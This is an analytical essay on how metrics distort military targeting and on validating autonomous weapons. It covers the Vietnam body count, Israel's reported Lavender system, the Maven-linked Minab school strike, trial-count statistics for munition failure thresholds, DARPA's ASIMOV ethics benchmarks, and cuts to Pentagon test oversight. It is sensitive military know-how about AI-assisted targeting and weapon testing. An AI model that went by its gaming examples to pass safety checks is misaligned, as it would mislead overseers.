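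The most notorious case is Operation Speedy Express, the 9th Infantry Division's campaign in the Mekong Delta from December 1968 to May 1969. According to Type Investigations (2008), the division claimed to have killed 10,899 enemy fighters while losing 267 Americans, but it captured only 748 weapons, about one for every 15 people it said it had killed. Retreating fighters may have carried some weapons away, so the ratio does not prove that the dead were civilians. But a soldier who took part wrote to the Army's chief of staff that the division's atrocities amounted to a My Lai massacre every month, and the Army's inspector general later estimated 5,000 to 7,000 civilian casualties. The Army rewarded the division's commander, Julian Ewell, with a promotion.

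Askonas (2017), in *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V*, disputes part of the familiar story about the body count. Westmoreland's headquarters collected more than 180 metrics and did not depend on this one. The total was probably within 15% or 20% of the truth, because the largest share came from artillery and bombing, where assessments were more controlled than in small infantry patrols. Askonas thinks headquarters instead erred by badly underestimating how many losses North Vietnam would accept and how well the enemy could limit those losses by declining to fight. Even an accurate count would therefore have been a poor proxy for progress in the war.

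In the field, the body count was open to distortion because the officers who reported it were also judged by it. They usually held a command for six to twelve months, which was long enough to raise a body count but too short to build support for the government in the villages. Many pursued kills at the expense of slower political work. This looks like surrogation, but an ambitious officer could have remembered the goal and still pursued kills to get promoted. The evidence that officers gamed the count, and that it was a poor proxy, is stronger than the evidence that they had forgotten the goal.

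### Lavender

In April 2024, two Israeli sister publications described Lavender, a system that the Israeli military had used to find targets in Gaza. Lavender is a decision-support tool, not an autonomous weapon, because it marks people as suspected militants and humans decide whether to bomb them. But its reported use shows how little a human decision may add when officers treat a statistic as permission.

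+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war. By their account, the Lavender system rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. About two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of its selections by hand and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved its use without requiring officers to examine the underlying intelligence. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, so a civilian man marked by mistake would pass the check. At its peak, Lavender marked 37,000 people, which would include 3,700 errors if a tenth were marked wrongly.

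The officers also said that in the first weeks the army set a fixed limit of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, without weighing each case. One officer said the limit later fell to five, which made it hard to bomb a militant at home with his family, and that commanders then raised it again.

The Israeli military (IDF) rejected this account in a reply to the Guardian. It said that the "system" is only a database for cross-referencing intelligence, that the IDF does not use AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist, and that analysts must verify each target independently. It also said that commanders assess the expected civilian harm separately for each target, and that the IDF does not carry out strikes when that harm would be excessive.

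RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that nobody can fully judge the reports unless the military opens its systems to inspection. Intimacies of Remote Warfare, a Dutch research project, cites the scholar Marijn Hoijtink's concern that the 90% figure reportedly comes from a single test and cannot be verified. Some of the military's own statements fit poorly with its denial. In a 2023 lecture that +972 obtained, an officer who ran an intelligence unit's AI centre described finding "dangerous people" by their resemblance to known militants, ranking the results and choosing a threshold. An article in the AI Incident Database quotes an earlier military statement that acknowledged "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace". These statements support the claim that such tools existed, but not the claims about 20-second reviews or casualty limits, which rest mainly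 on the officers' testimony.

If the officers are right, Lavender shows all three failures. The rating was a poor proxy because it measured resemblance to known operatives. According to one source, the training data included civil defence workers and employees of a Hamas-run ministry, which would have led the software to mark people like them. The sample check had a similar flaw, because it reportedly measured affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government, and not everyone with a link to Hamas is a lawful target. The sample size was adequate, since a few hundred cases are enough to estimate a rate to within a few percentage points. The 90% also took into account how rare militants are, because staff checked people whom Lavender had already marked.

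Pressure for more targets then undermined whatever the check had established. Because the number of attacks had fallen, one officer added about 1,200 people to a system that tracked when targets were at home. Another recalled superiors shouting for more targets, and said that on days when there were too few, the army attacked people with lower ratings. Suppose 90% of the 10,000 people above the original threshold are militants, and lowering the threshold adds another 10,000 people, half of them militants. Lavender would then be right about only 70% of the people it marked, even though the software had not changed and officers could still quote the 90% figure.

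The clearest sign of surrogation is a source's remark that "mistakes were treated statistically". An error rate for a group might help a commander decide whether a tool is worth using, but it cannot show whether a particular man is a fighter. If officers used the casualty limit as described, it had the same effect by letting commanders skip the legally required weighing of civilian harm against military advantage whenever expected deaths fell below the limit.

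Automation bias may also have contributed, since experiments have produced it in people with no quota to meet. But the reported pressure from superiors is enough to explain much of the behaviour, and better training in how to distrust a machine would not have removed that pressure.

### Maven and the school in Minab

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, American forces used Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that helps them find targets. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That is one every 86 seconds on average, but each target may have received more than 86 seconds of attention, because staff can work on many targets at once and prepare some of them long before a war.

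On the same day, a missile hit a primary school in Minab. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults killed, according to KEYT, a Californian broadcaster. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

In March, unnamed officials told reporters about the provisional findings of a US military investigation. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) says that the United States carried out the attack, contrary to President Trump's suggestions. The Washington Post (2026) adds that outdated targeting data may have been the cause. KEYT's sources said that American intelligence had listed the site as a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and an official told the broadcaster that the failures went back years and involved several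 layers of potential missteps.

In July, three sources gave CNN a more damaging explanation. They said that the Pentagon's target-development software had repeatedly warned staff to recheck old intelligence, that officials bypassed the warnings for "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the strike (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). Newsweek also lists over-reliance on AI among the causes officials have given to the press.

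It is unclear what part AI played. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data tools were to blame, and that Anthropic's Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a human made the final decision, but this is his opinion, not a finding of the inquiry. People can also make this kind of mistake without AI, as in the Belgrade embassy bombing.

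The Pentagon had still not published its findings on 26 November, according to Newsweek. Investigators had sent them to Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the region, in April. In early July, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had not directly accepted blame, even though the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. Members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

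On this evidence, Minab is not a clear case of a metric displacing its goal. If CNN's sources are right, the software had a useful indicator, the age of the intelligence, and people ignored it, which is closer to the opposite problem. The number of targets struck per day could have played the same role as the body count, since it rewards speed and counts a strike on a school the same as one on a naval base. But there is no public evidence that anyone set a quota or judged officers by that figure, and commanders have ordinary military reasons to strike quickly at the start of a war. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) draws a narrower conclusion, that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. That would hold whether the cause was a quota, a careless officer or bad software.

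### Why figures are still worth having

It is far from certain that careful judgement would have replaced metrics in the weeks after Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. One of +972's sources, a senior officer, defended Lavender by saying that he had "much more trust in a statistical mechanism" than in a soldier who had just lost a friend. Another source thought the army's permissiveness had an element of revenge. An officer who picks targets in anger can claim to be exercising judgement, and a superior without figures would find it hard to prove otherwise.

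Outsiders can also check numbers. In Speedy Express, journalists could compare the body count with the number of weapons captured because the division had reported both. The dispute over Lavender involves specific figures, such as 90%, 20 seconds and 15 civilians, which an inspector with access to the records could confirm or refute. The military's answer that it assesses each target individually would be much harder to test without a record of how long those assessments took and how often they stopped an attack.

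Minab suggests that some figures deserve more weight than they got. If the Pentagon recorded the age of the newest intelligence behind each target, an auditor could count how many of the 1,000 strikes relied on information more than a year old. The auditor could also count how often staff dismissed a warning and check whether those strikes went wrong more often than the rest. Commanders might game these figures too, for example by having somebody glance at an old photograph and enter a new date, but investigators could compare those entries with the photographs.

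The argument is stronger for figures that people collect for later scrutiny than for figures they use to decide on the spot whether to attack. A military can record how many civilians it expects each strike to kill without telling officers that any number below 15 is acceptable.

### Remedies

*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* draws on case studies to propose a framework for limiting the harm from overused metrics. Case studies can show how a metric went wrong, but to show that a remedy works, a military would have to compare similar units with and without it. Such comparisons seem to be missing for targeting and weapons, though the cases above give some indication of what to expect.

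Using several measures makes it harder to improve one by letting the others get worse. It works best when improving one measure tends to worsen another, as when an auditor pairs a count of targets with the share that turned out to be wrong. But Westmoreland's headquarters had over 180 metrics and still misread the war. Askonas blames the lack of a strategy from which staff could have worked out which ones mattered. A second measure also helps only if somebody acts when the two disagree. In Speedy Express, the weapons count clearly contradicted the body count, but the Army promoted Ewell anyway.

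Undisclosed tests address gaming directly. If the 20 cheating officers had faced new questions, they would have failed at either pass mark. Askonas similarly argues that the body count in Vietnam would have stayed useful if headquarters could have collected it in total secrecy. This is plausible but hypothetical, and secrecy has a drawback when a state hides a control score's thresholds from inspectors as well as enemies. A reasonable compromise is to publish an exam's pass mark and the kinds of scenario it covers, but keep the particular scenarios secret.

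Outcome audits, which compare a figure with what happened afterwards, have the best record of these remedies, because counting duds in Lebanon showed that the M85's official failure rate was far too low. The independence of the audit matters as much as the count. In Vietnam, assessments of artillery and bombing were more reliable than those of infantry patrols, whose officers had more freedom to inflate the numbers. An audit can also fail because its findings are withheld. Investigators in the Minab case delivered theirs within about two months, but the Pentagon would not release them, so outsiders could not use them.

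Rotating indicators would stop people from settling into a strategy for gaming any one of them, but nobody can follow a trend if the measure keeps changing. A military could avoid this problem by collecting every indicator continuously and drawing lots at the end of each year to decide which would count towards promotions. Officers would then have to take all of them seriously, although they could still neglect anything not on the list, such as the slow political work in Vietnam's villages. There is little evidence either way on whether this would work in an army.

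None of these remedies does much about surrogation, because an officer can stop thinking about the goal even when the number is accurate and nobody has gamed it. One option is to use a number to trigger a decision instead of replacing it. +972 cites Peter Gersten, an American general in the campaign against Islamic State, who said that the acceptable number of civilian deaths for a low-level commander was typically zero. A strike that might kill 15 civilians departed from procedure, and he needed special permission for it from the head of Central Command. The Israeli officers described a similar limit, but nobody had to ask permission for strikes below it. Gersten's recollection does not show that the American procedure saved lives, and a senior officer who receives many such requests may start to approve them out of habit. An auditor could watch for this by counting the officer's refusals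 and reading the reasons given for approvals.

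## How can a threshold be validated before a weapon is fielded?

Audits of past attacks come too late for the people a weapon has already killed, so a military also needs evidence before it fields the weapon. Suppose a defence ministry requires a radar-hunting munition to attack the wrong object in fewer than 1% of its attacks, and requires officers to pass an exam on how it behaves. Testers have to find out whether the munition meets the 1% limit, and whether meeting the limit and passing the exam predict anything about control in a war. Statistics can answer the first question fairly precisely, but answering the second requires other evidence, some of which nobody can collect on a test range.

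### How many trials a 1% limit needs

Suppose a munition attacks the wrong object with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without such a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A munition that fails 1% of the time would get through 100 trials without a failure 37% of the time, so such a result is weak evidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

Testers commonly want the chance of being fooled like this to be at most 5%. They therefore need enough trials that (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05. Taking logarithms gives:

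*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

For a 1% failure rate, this is −2.996 / −0.01005, or 298.07, so testers need 299 trials without a failure. For 0.1%, they need 2,995. Dividing three by the failure rate gives roughly the same numbers.

A tester who gets this result can claim "95% confidence" that the rate is below the limit, meaning that a munition at or above the limit would have produced such a clean record at most 5% of the time. The probability that this munition's rate is below the limit need not be 95%, because it also depends on how good such munitions usually are.

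One failure doesn't have to end the test, but it makes the test longer.

| Failure rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Trials if none fails | Trials if one fails | Trials if two fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

The testers must decide how many failures to allow before they start. Suppose they plan 299 trials with no failures allowed, but after one failure they extend the test to 473 trials and pass the munition if they see no more. This raises the chance that a munition with a 1% failure rate passes from 5% to about 7.6%. If a manufacturer could instead repeat the 299-trial test up to ten times and report only the best result, the same munition would pass about 40% of the time.

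The test would also reject many weapons that meet the threshold. A munition that fails 0.5% of the time, half the permitted rate, would pass 299 trials without a failure only 22% of the time. Even one that fails 0.1% of the time would fail the test about one time in four. A ministry can reduce this problem by allowing a few failures in a longer test, but it has to pay for the extra trials. Norway could afford to test 9,408 M85 bomblets because each artillery shell carried 49 of them, whereas each flight of a loitering munition tests only one weapon. Testers can stop it before impact and reuse it, though, because they are measuring its choice of target.

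### Ten environments and ten trials a day

Reliability depends on the setting and the user, so a munition that works over open sea may fail near a port. If the 1% limit has to hold in each of ten environments, testers need 299 trials without a failure in each, or 2,990 in all. At ten trials a day, that would take about ten months, and testing to a 0.1% limit would take more than eight years.

If testers instead spread 300 trials evenly over the ten environments, 30 clean trials in an environment would rule out only failure rates above about 9.5% there. Suppose the munition never fails in nine environments but attacks the wrong object one time in 20 on the edge of a town. Its average failure rate is 0.5%, but a commander who launches it near a town faces a 5% rate. Testers would still have a 21% chance of seeing no failures in the 30 town trials.

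Full testing in every environment has the opposite problem, because a ministry that insisted on a perfect record would reject nearly every munition, including excellent ones. A munition with a failure rate of 0.1% in every environment, a tenth of the limit, would have only about a 5% chance of getting through all 2,990 trials without a failure. The ministry would have to allow some failures, run still more trials, or certify the munition for fewer environments.

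All these figures hold only if trials are independent, which they often aren't. Suppose testers fly ten missions a day for 30 days. Missions on the same day share the same weather, the same decoys and perhaps the same crew, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Statisticians often allow for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of trials in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With *m* = 10 and *ρ* = 0.5, the 300 missions are equivalent to about 55 independent ones. If none failed, testers could rule out only failure rates above about 5.3%. To get the equivalent of 299 independent trials, they would need roughly 1,645 missions.

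The correlation is hard to know in advance, and engineers can easily increase it without noticing. If the software is deterministic, replaying one recording through it 1,000 times produces 1,000 identical results, which amount to one trial. Changing the time of day or the angle of approach helps only if those changes affect what makes the seeker fail.

### After a software update

The 299 trials tested one version of the software. If engineers retrain the seeker on new recordings, those trials do not validate the new version unless someone can show that it behaves the same way. Without that evidence, a munition updated monthly would need 3,588 failure-free trials a year in each environment.

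In *Winning by the Rules*, Wood and Hamilton (2026) point out that there are strong operational reasons to retrain fielded models on recent data from the theatre of war, but testing one version can take longer than a company needs to develop the next. They add that small changes to the training data can shift a model's behaviour in significant ways that are hard to work out.

Testers can save some work by comparing versions. They could run both on 10,000 varied recordings and count how often the two choose different targets. If they never do, the zero-failure rule gives 95% confidence that they differ on less than 0.03% of inputs like the recorded ones. The new version's failure rate can't exceed the old one's by more than the share of cases where the two differ, so it would be below about 1.03%. (Both figures could be wrong, so the joint confidence is at least 90% rather than 95%.)

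Replaying recorded trials through the old and new versions of a seeker works best when the update barely changes its behavior. Engineers usually retrain a seeker to change its behavior, for example when the enemy has introduced a new decoy. They can then examine the cases where the versions differ, but they also need new trials against the decoy. And if the new version turns left where the old one turned right, the recording doesn't show what the seeker would have detected next.

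A weapon that keeps learning in the field is even harder to validate, because it has no fixed version to test. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) warns that such self-adaptive systems may alter their own operating parameters beyond what people can monitor or control. A ministry could require that the munition's software stay frozen between approvals, so that the fielded weapon would at least be the version that was tested, but the weapon would then adapt more slowly to the enemy.

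### Does meeting the threshold predict control?

A measure is valid for a purpose if it supports the conclusions people draw from it. A driving test, for example, may give the same result whichever examiner conducts it, but someone has to compare test results with accident records to find out whether people who pass have fewer accidents. Likewise, running the exam for our munition's officers more often, or marking it more strictly, would not show whether it predicts what officers do in a war.

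Before fielding a weapon, a ministry could give 200 officers the exam and then send all of them, including those who failed, on simulated missions. A panel that doesn't know the exam results would question each officer and judge whether the officer foresaw what the munition would do and had good reason to launch it. If those who passed did no better than those who failed, the pass mark would have no value as evidence of control. The panel's judgement is fallible, but it must be independent of the exam for the comparison to test the pass mark.

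Validation should include the officers who failed the exam, which is possible only before fielding. Once the exam is compulsory, only officers who passed can launch the munition, so there will be no wartime data on the others. Analysts could still compare officers with high and low passing scores, but the difference between them may be small.

Real attacks would be better evidence than simulated ones, but they accumulate slowly. Suppose officers above some score have a wrong strike in 1% of attacks and officers below it in 3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, analysts would need about 770 attacks by each group. Wrong strikes are also an imperfect sign of poor control, so analysts would need to investigate successful attacks as well, to find out what the officers knew when they launched.

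### Ways of testing, and an enemy who adapts

Militaries can gather such evidence in several ways, including field trials with the crews who will use the weapon. POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from a Washington watchdog group, explains that such operational testing assesses whether a weapon will be useful in combat, not just whether it meets its specifications. Tired soldiers with ordinary training might misread a display that engineers find obvious, and a trial can show this while there is still time to change it.

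Field trials can also include a team that plays the enemy and changes its tactics during the exercise. This can show how a crew reacts to a surprise and whether it stops using the munition when conditions change, but not which surprises a real enemy will think of. The team usually comes from the same armed forces, has limited time to prepare, and follows safety rules that an enemy would ignore. Crews also know they are in a trial, so they may be more alert than they would be weeks into a campaign.

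Simulation is much cheaper than live testing and can cover situations too dangerous to stage, but the simulator itself has to be tested. The best check is to record its predictions for a set of live flights and then fly them. If it correctly predicted the munition's choice of target in all of 59 independent flights, testers could be 95% confident that it is wrong less than 5% of the time. Suppose they then simulate 100,000 attacks and find that 0.1% go wrong. The real failure rate could still be about 5%, because the simulator's possible error is much larger than the failure rate they are trying to measure. To rule out a rate that high, they would need more live flights rather than more simulated attacks.

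A simulator can represent an adapting enemy only as well as its designers can imagine one. It is good for testing thousands of variations on a known trick, such as different numbers and positions of decoys. But if the enemy finds a new kind of signal that confuses the seeker, the simulator may not include the physics needed to show the problem.

In adversarial testing, experts look for ways to make the weapon fail. This addresses a weakness in the zero-failure rule, which accounts only for accidental failures. Suppose a certain radar signal always draws the munition to a hospital, and the signal occurs by chance in one attack in 100,000. A test with 2,995 random trials has about a 3% chance of including it. But an enemy who discovered the signal could send it during every attack, which would raise the failure rate from almost zero to 100% without any change to the munition.

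A good team of attackers might find that signal in a week. Their successes would prove that a weakness exists, but not how often it will matter, because they chose their cases to cause failures. If they find nothing, they have shown only that this team couldn't find a weakness with the time and equipment it had. That is still useful, especially if the ministry paid them for each weakness and gave them access to the software.

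The remaining option is to field the weapon in stages and monitor it. A military might first use the munition only over open sea and with a radio link, then near coasts, and near towns only if its record stays good. This is the only method that tests the weapon against the actual enemy. However, the enemy may save a trick for a more important battle, so a good early record doesn't guarantee good results later.

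Commanders monitoring a munition in use need a rule for when to suspend it. Suppose they suspend it after two wrong strikes in any batch of 50 attacks. If its failure rate is still 1%, they would suspend it by mistake in about 9% of batches. If the enemy has pushed the rate up to 10%, they would suspend it in 97% of batches, after about 20 attacks on average. However, the rule takes effect only after two wrong strikes have happened and somebody has recognised them as wrong, which can take months when the munition destroys both its own seeker and the object it hit.

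Wood and Hamilton write that militaries in Ukraine have adapted software, electronic warfare and tactics within days. A test record that took ten months to compile may therefore reflect methods the enemy no longer uses. It can still show that the weapon performs basic tasks well, and a weapon that can't cope with last year's decoys is unlikely to cope with this year's. But while 299 trials without a failure can support a claim about today's failure rate, no test before fielding can provide the same support for a claim about next year's.

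### DARPA's attempt to measure ethical readiness

The most ambitious official effort to build a quantitative test for autonomous weapons is an American research programme called ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values). DARPA's *ASIMOV* describes the programme's aim as creating benchmarks that objectively measure the "ethical difficulty" of a situation and the readiness of an autonomous system to perform in it. The programme doesn't build weapons or write the software that controls them.

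DARPA's call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), sets out two 12-month phases. Researchers start from the Pentagon's five principles for AI (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable) and break each one down into things a computer can record, such as whether a weapon detected a person close to its target. They then generate many simulated missions of increasing difficulty and score the weapon's software on "autonomy readiness levels", modelled on a scale engineers have used for new technology since the 1970s.

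DARPA also set targets for the benchmarks themselves. Coverage is the share of test situations that a benchmark can measure, and the target is 80% in the first phase and 95% in the second. Repeatability is how consistently a benchmark scores situations that differ only slightly, and the targets are 68% and then 95%. A government team checks both independently. In the second phase, researchers must also find the smallest set of inputs that preserves most of the coverage, so that testers can use the benchmark in practice.

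These targets would detect an incomplete or erratic benchmark, but not necessarily an invalid one. DARPA defines repeatability as returning the correct level, but in its worked example it only counts how many of 50 similar situations get the same score. By that count, a benchmark that put every weapon at level five would be perfectly repeatable. A better check on validity is DARPA's plan to have an outside group with expertise in ethics and law review the results of each round of tests, since DARPA can compare the scores with the group's judgement. The second phase also calls for field data to calibrate the simulations. DARPA concedes that simulated data can't fully reproduce what real sensors pick up, but it mainly wants to test a weapon's reasoning about a situation rather than its perception.

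DARPA announced the contracts in December 2024, naming seven organisations: CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX, Saab, Systems & Technology Research and the University of New South Wales (UNSW) (DARPA, 2024). According to Military Embedded Systems, CoVar represents a scenario and the commander's intentions as networks of linked facts, and CoVar's technology chief calls the result "a new mathematics of ethics". UNSW is working with Arizona State University on a project called "Adversarial Generative Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems". The project's leader, Deane-Peter Baker, says in ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* that earlier international debate stayed general, whereas this project evaluates particular systems.

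The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said in the announcement, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible." He expected that the programme would at least help researchers agree on which benchmarks they need.

Peter Asaro, vice chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, has stronger doubts. Quoted in The New Republic, he argues that ethics isn't quantitative and that people develop moral character by making mistakes and learning from them. This is an objection to building a moral machine, which ASIMOV doesn't attempt. It has less force against a test that counts how often a drone marks targets next to bystanders. The New Republic also reports that DARPA budgeted $5 million for the programme in 2024 and $22 million for 2025. A rejected applicant complained that DARPA was paying RTX, a weapons maker, to work out the ethics of weapons. This conflict of interest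 makes the government's independent checks more important.

DARPA said from the beginning, in its call for proposals, that it expected to make several awards and might later drop some teams. This weakens the magazine's suggestion that DARPA split the money into small awards because its leaders may consider the research a dead end. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor and visiting scholar at DARPA, gives a more convincing reason for the programme. She thinks it would be useful to show more definitively whether a computer can capture ethics.

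### Results so far

The fullest published result is in *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026). DARPA funded the work, and several of the researchers are at Kitware, which says it has a $3.9 million ASIMOV contract (Kitware, 2024). The paper doesn't mention ASIMOV, but it uses its five principles and readiness levels. The researchers broke the principles down into 135 observable quantities and tested software that flies a small simulated drone on a mission to search an area and report objects such as a mobile radar.

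Diller and colleagues ran the drone in 215 set-ups, varying its direction of approach, how well the targets were hidden, and how many civilians were nearby and how close they were. The drone recognised targets and bystanders well and usually accomplished its mission. But it often marked targets close to civilians when it should have held back, even in set-ups that the benchmark rated as easy. They conclude that nobody should deploy it where civilian bystanders are likely. The drone would have passed a test of mission success alone, so the benchmark has already revealed an important flaw that such a test would miss.

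The benchmark's numbers need more careful interpretation. In most of the examples that Diller and colleagues give, "ethical difficulty" is the difficulty of seeing, since it rises with rain, fog, altitude and distance from midday. A set-up's difficulty is the lowest rating among these factors, so a test in the thickest fog on a dry day counts as easy. This is cautious when a drone succeeds, because it gets credit only for an easy test. But a drone that fails is recorded as failing an easy test, which could make it look worse than it is.

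The scoring rule can also make a drone look better when it fails a test. The readiness score is the lowest difficulty among the tests the drone passes. In a worked example, a drone passes three tests with difficulties of 30, 50 and 80 and scores 30. In a second run it fails the test at 30, so its score rises to 50. Its average over the two runs is 40, although it would have been 30 if the drone had passed everything. Diller and colleagues report a separate confidence figure, which falls from 100% to 83% in this example and reveals the failure. If a ministry set a threshold for the readiness score alone, a drone could meet it by failing its easiest tests.

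Even passing a given test in all 215 set-ups would support only the claim that a drone's failure rate is below about 1.4%, and only for simulated areas like these. Diller and colleagues accept that simulation can't measure how reliable a physical off switch is or how well a drone resists deliberate manipulation. Both are central to human control. The tests were also automated and involved no operator, so the results describe the drone's behaviour but not how well anyone controls it.

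Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) study how to combine such measurements in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*. They work at the UNSW school that contributes to ASIMOV, and the Pentagon funded their research. They compare two imaginary scenarios for an autonomous weapon, scoring each on protection of the weapon's own side and on proportionality. A high proportionality score means that the expected harm is easier to justify. Scenario 1 averages 15 for protection and 4 for proportionality, and Scenario 2 averages 8 and 10. They then try three automatic ways of weighting the two scores.

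| Weighting method | Weight on protection | Weight on proportionality | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How evenly each score's variation is spread over the scenarios | 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| How far that variation departs from an expert's expectations | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |
| Comparison of each score's variation with the other's | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.50 | 9.00 |

Two of the three weighting methods favour using the weapon in Scenario 1, while the third, which draws on an expert's expectations, favours using it in Scenario 2. The ranking changes when the weight on protection passes 46%, and two of the methods give protection a weight close to that. Akay and colleagues take this as a reason to include human judgement when setting the weights.

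Akay and colleagues' general approach has a more serious problem if it is used to set a threshold. They argue that a measure that hardly varies should count for less, such as casualties that remain high in every scenario. This is reasonable when someone has to pick one of several options, but a threshold also has to detect when every option is unacceptable, and this method would give casualties the least weight in that case. They also assume that acceptable measures already exist for things like proportionality, but finding those measures is the hardest part of the task.

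These results partly answer Klausutis's question. Researchers can build a test to detect dangerous behaviour that a simple count of successful missions would miss, but they have not shown that a higher readiness score predicts better conduct outside the simulator. Showing that would require real weapons, real crews and a comparison like the one with the 200 officers.

### Who checks the tests

Someone other than the manufacturer has to decide whether trials were realistic, independent and complete. In the United States, the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation does much of this work. Congress created it in 1983, after rifles jammed in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun called the Sergeant York failed its tests. The office oversees operational testing by the army, navy and air force, and reports to both Congress and the defence secretary.

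In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (27 May 2025), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel and end its contractor support. He argued that the office slowed weapons delivery by doing redundant work its founding law did not require, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

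The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the effects a year later. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 weapon programmes on its list. Staff told the auditors that they now had more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both, and that they thought this raised the risk of soldiers receiving weapons with undocumented faults. These are the views of people whose colleagues had just lost their jobs, and GAO doesn't identify a weapon that reached soldiers with such a fault. But the auditors also found that when the contract with an outside data manager stopped, staff had trouble for about two months getting test data, which anyone would need to check a claim of 299 clean trials.

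Members of Congress who oppose the cuts quote further figures from the audit in a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026). Civilian posts fell from 126 to 30 while the oversight list shrank from 265 programmes to 173, so the load rose from about two programmes per civilian post to nearly six. The members also write that the testing office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website by the end of July 2026. Those reports showed outsiders which weapons had failed which tests, so their removal makes any official claim about a threshold harder to dispute.

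Some weapons are not overseen by the testing office at all. In February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of the about 110 projects on the Pentagon's faster route for buying new technology. Its staff told GAO that the armed services could use this route to escape some testing requirements. A military that plans to update its software every month has good reasons to want a faster route, but programmes updated that often also have the greatest need for someone to check what each update changed.

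### Pressure for faster approval

In 2026, funding for autonomous weapons grew much faster than the capacity to test and review them under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on such weapons. Senator Joni Ernst, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on military technology, said in May that the budget for one Pentagon autonomous warfare group would rise from $225 million to $55 billion in a year, according to The Cipher Brief. She added that the Pentagon was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive "was not designed to contemplate".

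Hegseth also pressured officials who hold up approvals. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, in a 5 November memo, he told senior officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a task force. The memo also routes completed legal reviews through the task force's legal adviser and drops a line from an earlier version about who would help coordinate a review before fielding.

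There is a good argument for recording the harm caused by delay. If a base has no defence against drones because an official is waiting for another test, soldiers may die, and those deaths are as real as the ones a faulty weapon would cause. But a record of delays and denials leaves out weapons approved too early, so officials judged by it would do best to approve everything. Hegseth could correct this by also recording approvals that ended in an accident or a withdrawal.

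### Legal weapons reviews

States that belong to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, must check whether international law would forbid a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has carried out similar reviews as a matter of policy since 1974. Wood and Hamilton distinguish this legal review from the senior-level review under Directive 3000.09, which determines whether a weapon satisfies Pentagon policy, and from test and evaluation, which establishes what the weapon can do. All three rely on the same evidence, so poor trials undermine all of them.

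The campaign group Article 36 proposed using legal reviews to assess human control in *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017). Some states wanted a new duty to keep weapons under human control, while others thought existing reviews were enough. Article 36 argued that the duty and the reviews depend on each other. A review only applies existing law, so reviewers would have no specific basis for asking about control without a new duty, and states would have no practical way to put that duty into effect without reviews.

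The group Article 36 listed questions for reviewers instead of setting a pass mark. Reviewers would ask which military objects match the sensor pattern that the weapon treats as a target, and which other objects or people might also match it. They would also ask whether the area and duration of an attack are limited enough for a commander to judge its consequences, and whether the commander can deactivate the weapon after launch. The answers affect each other, so a weapon with a broad target pattern might need a smaller area and a shorter search than one with a narrow pattern. The group accepted that these questions don't provide a clear boundary between sufficient and insufficient control.

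Test results would help answer several of the questions. Trials can show how often the munition mistakes an airport radar for a military one, and Article 36 wanted reviewers to have data from sufficiently realistic conditions. But two honest reviewers could look at the same 299 trials and disagree about whether a commander would have "sufficient" understanding. Each state also reviews its own weapons, so the reviewer usually works for the government that wants to use them.

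The group argued that software changes could fundamentally change human control and should lead to a new review, as should connecting an existing armed drone to a separate computer that gives it targets. But if every small correction requires a full review, engineers may postpone corrections that would make the weapon safer. Reviewers would need a way to separate trivial changes from important ones, and could reasonably start by comparing the old and new versions of the software on thousands of recordings.

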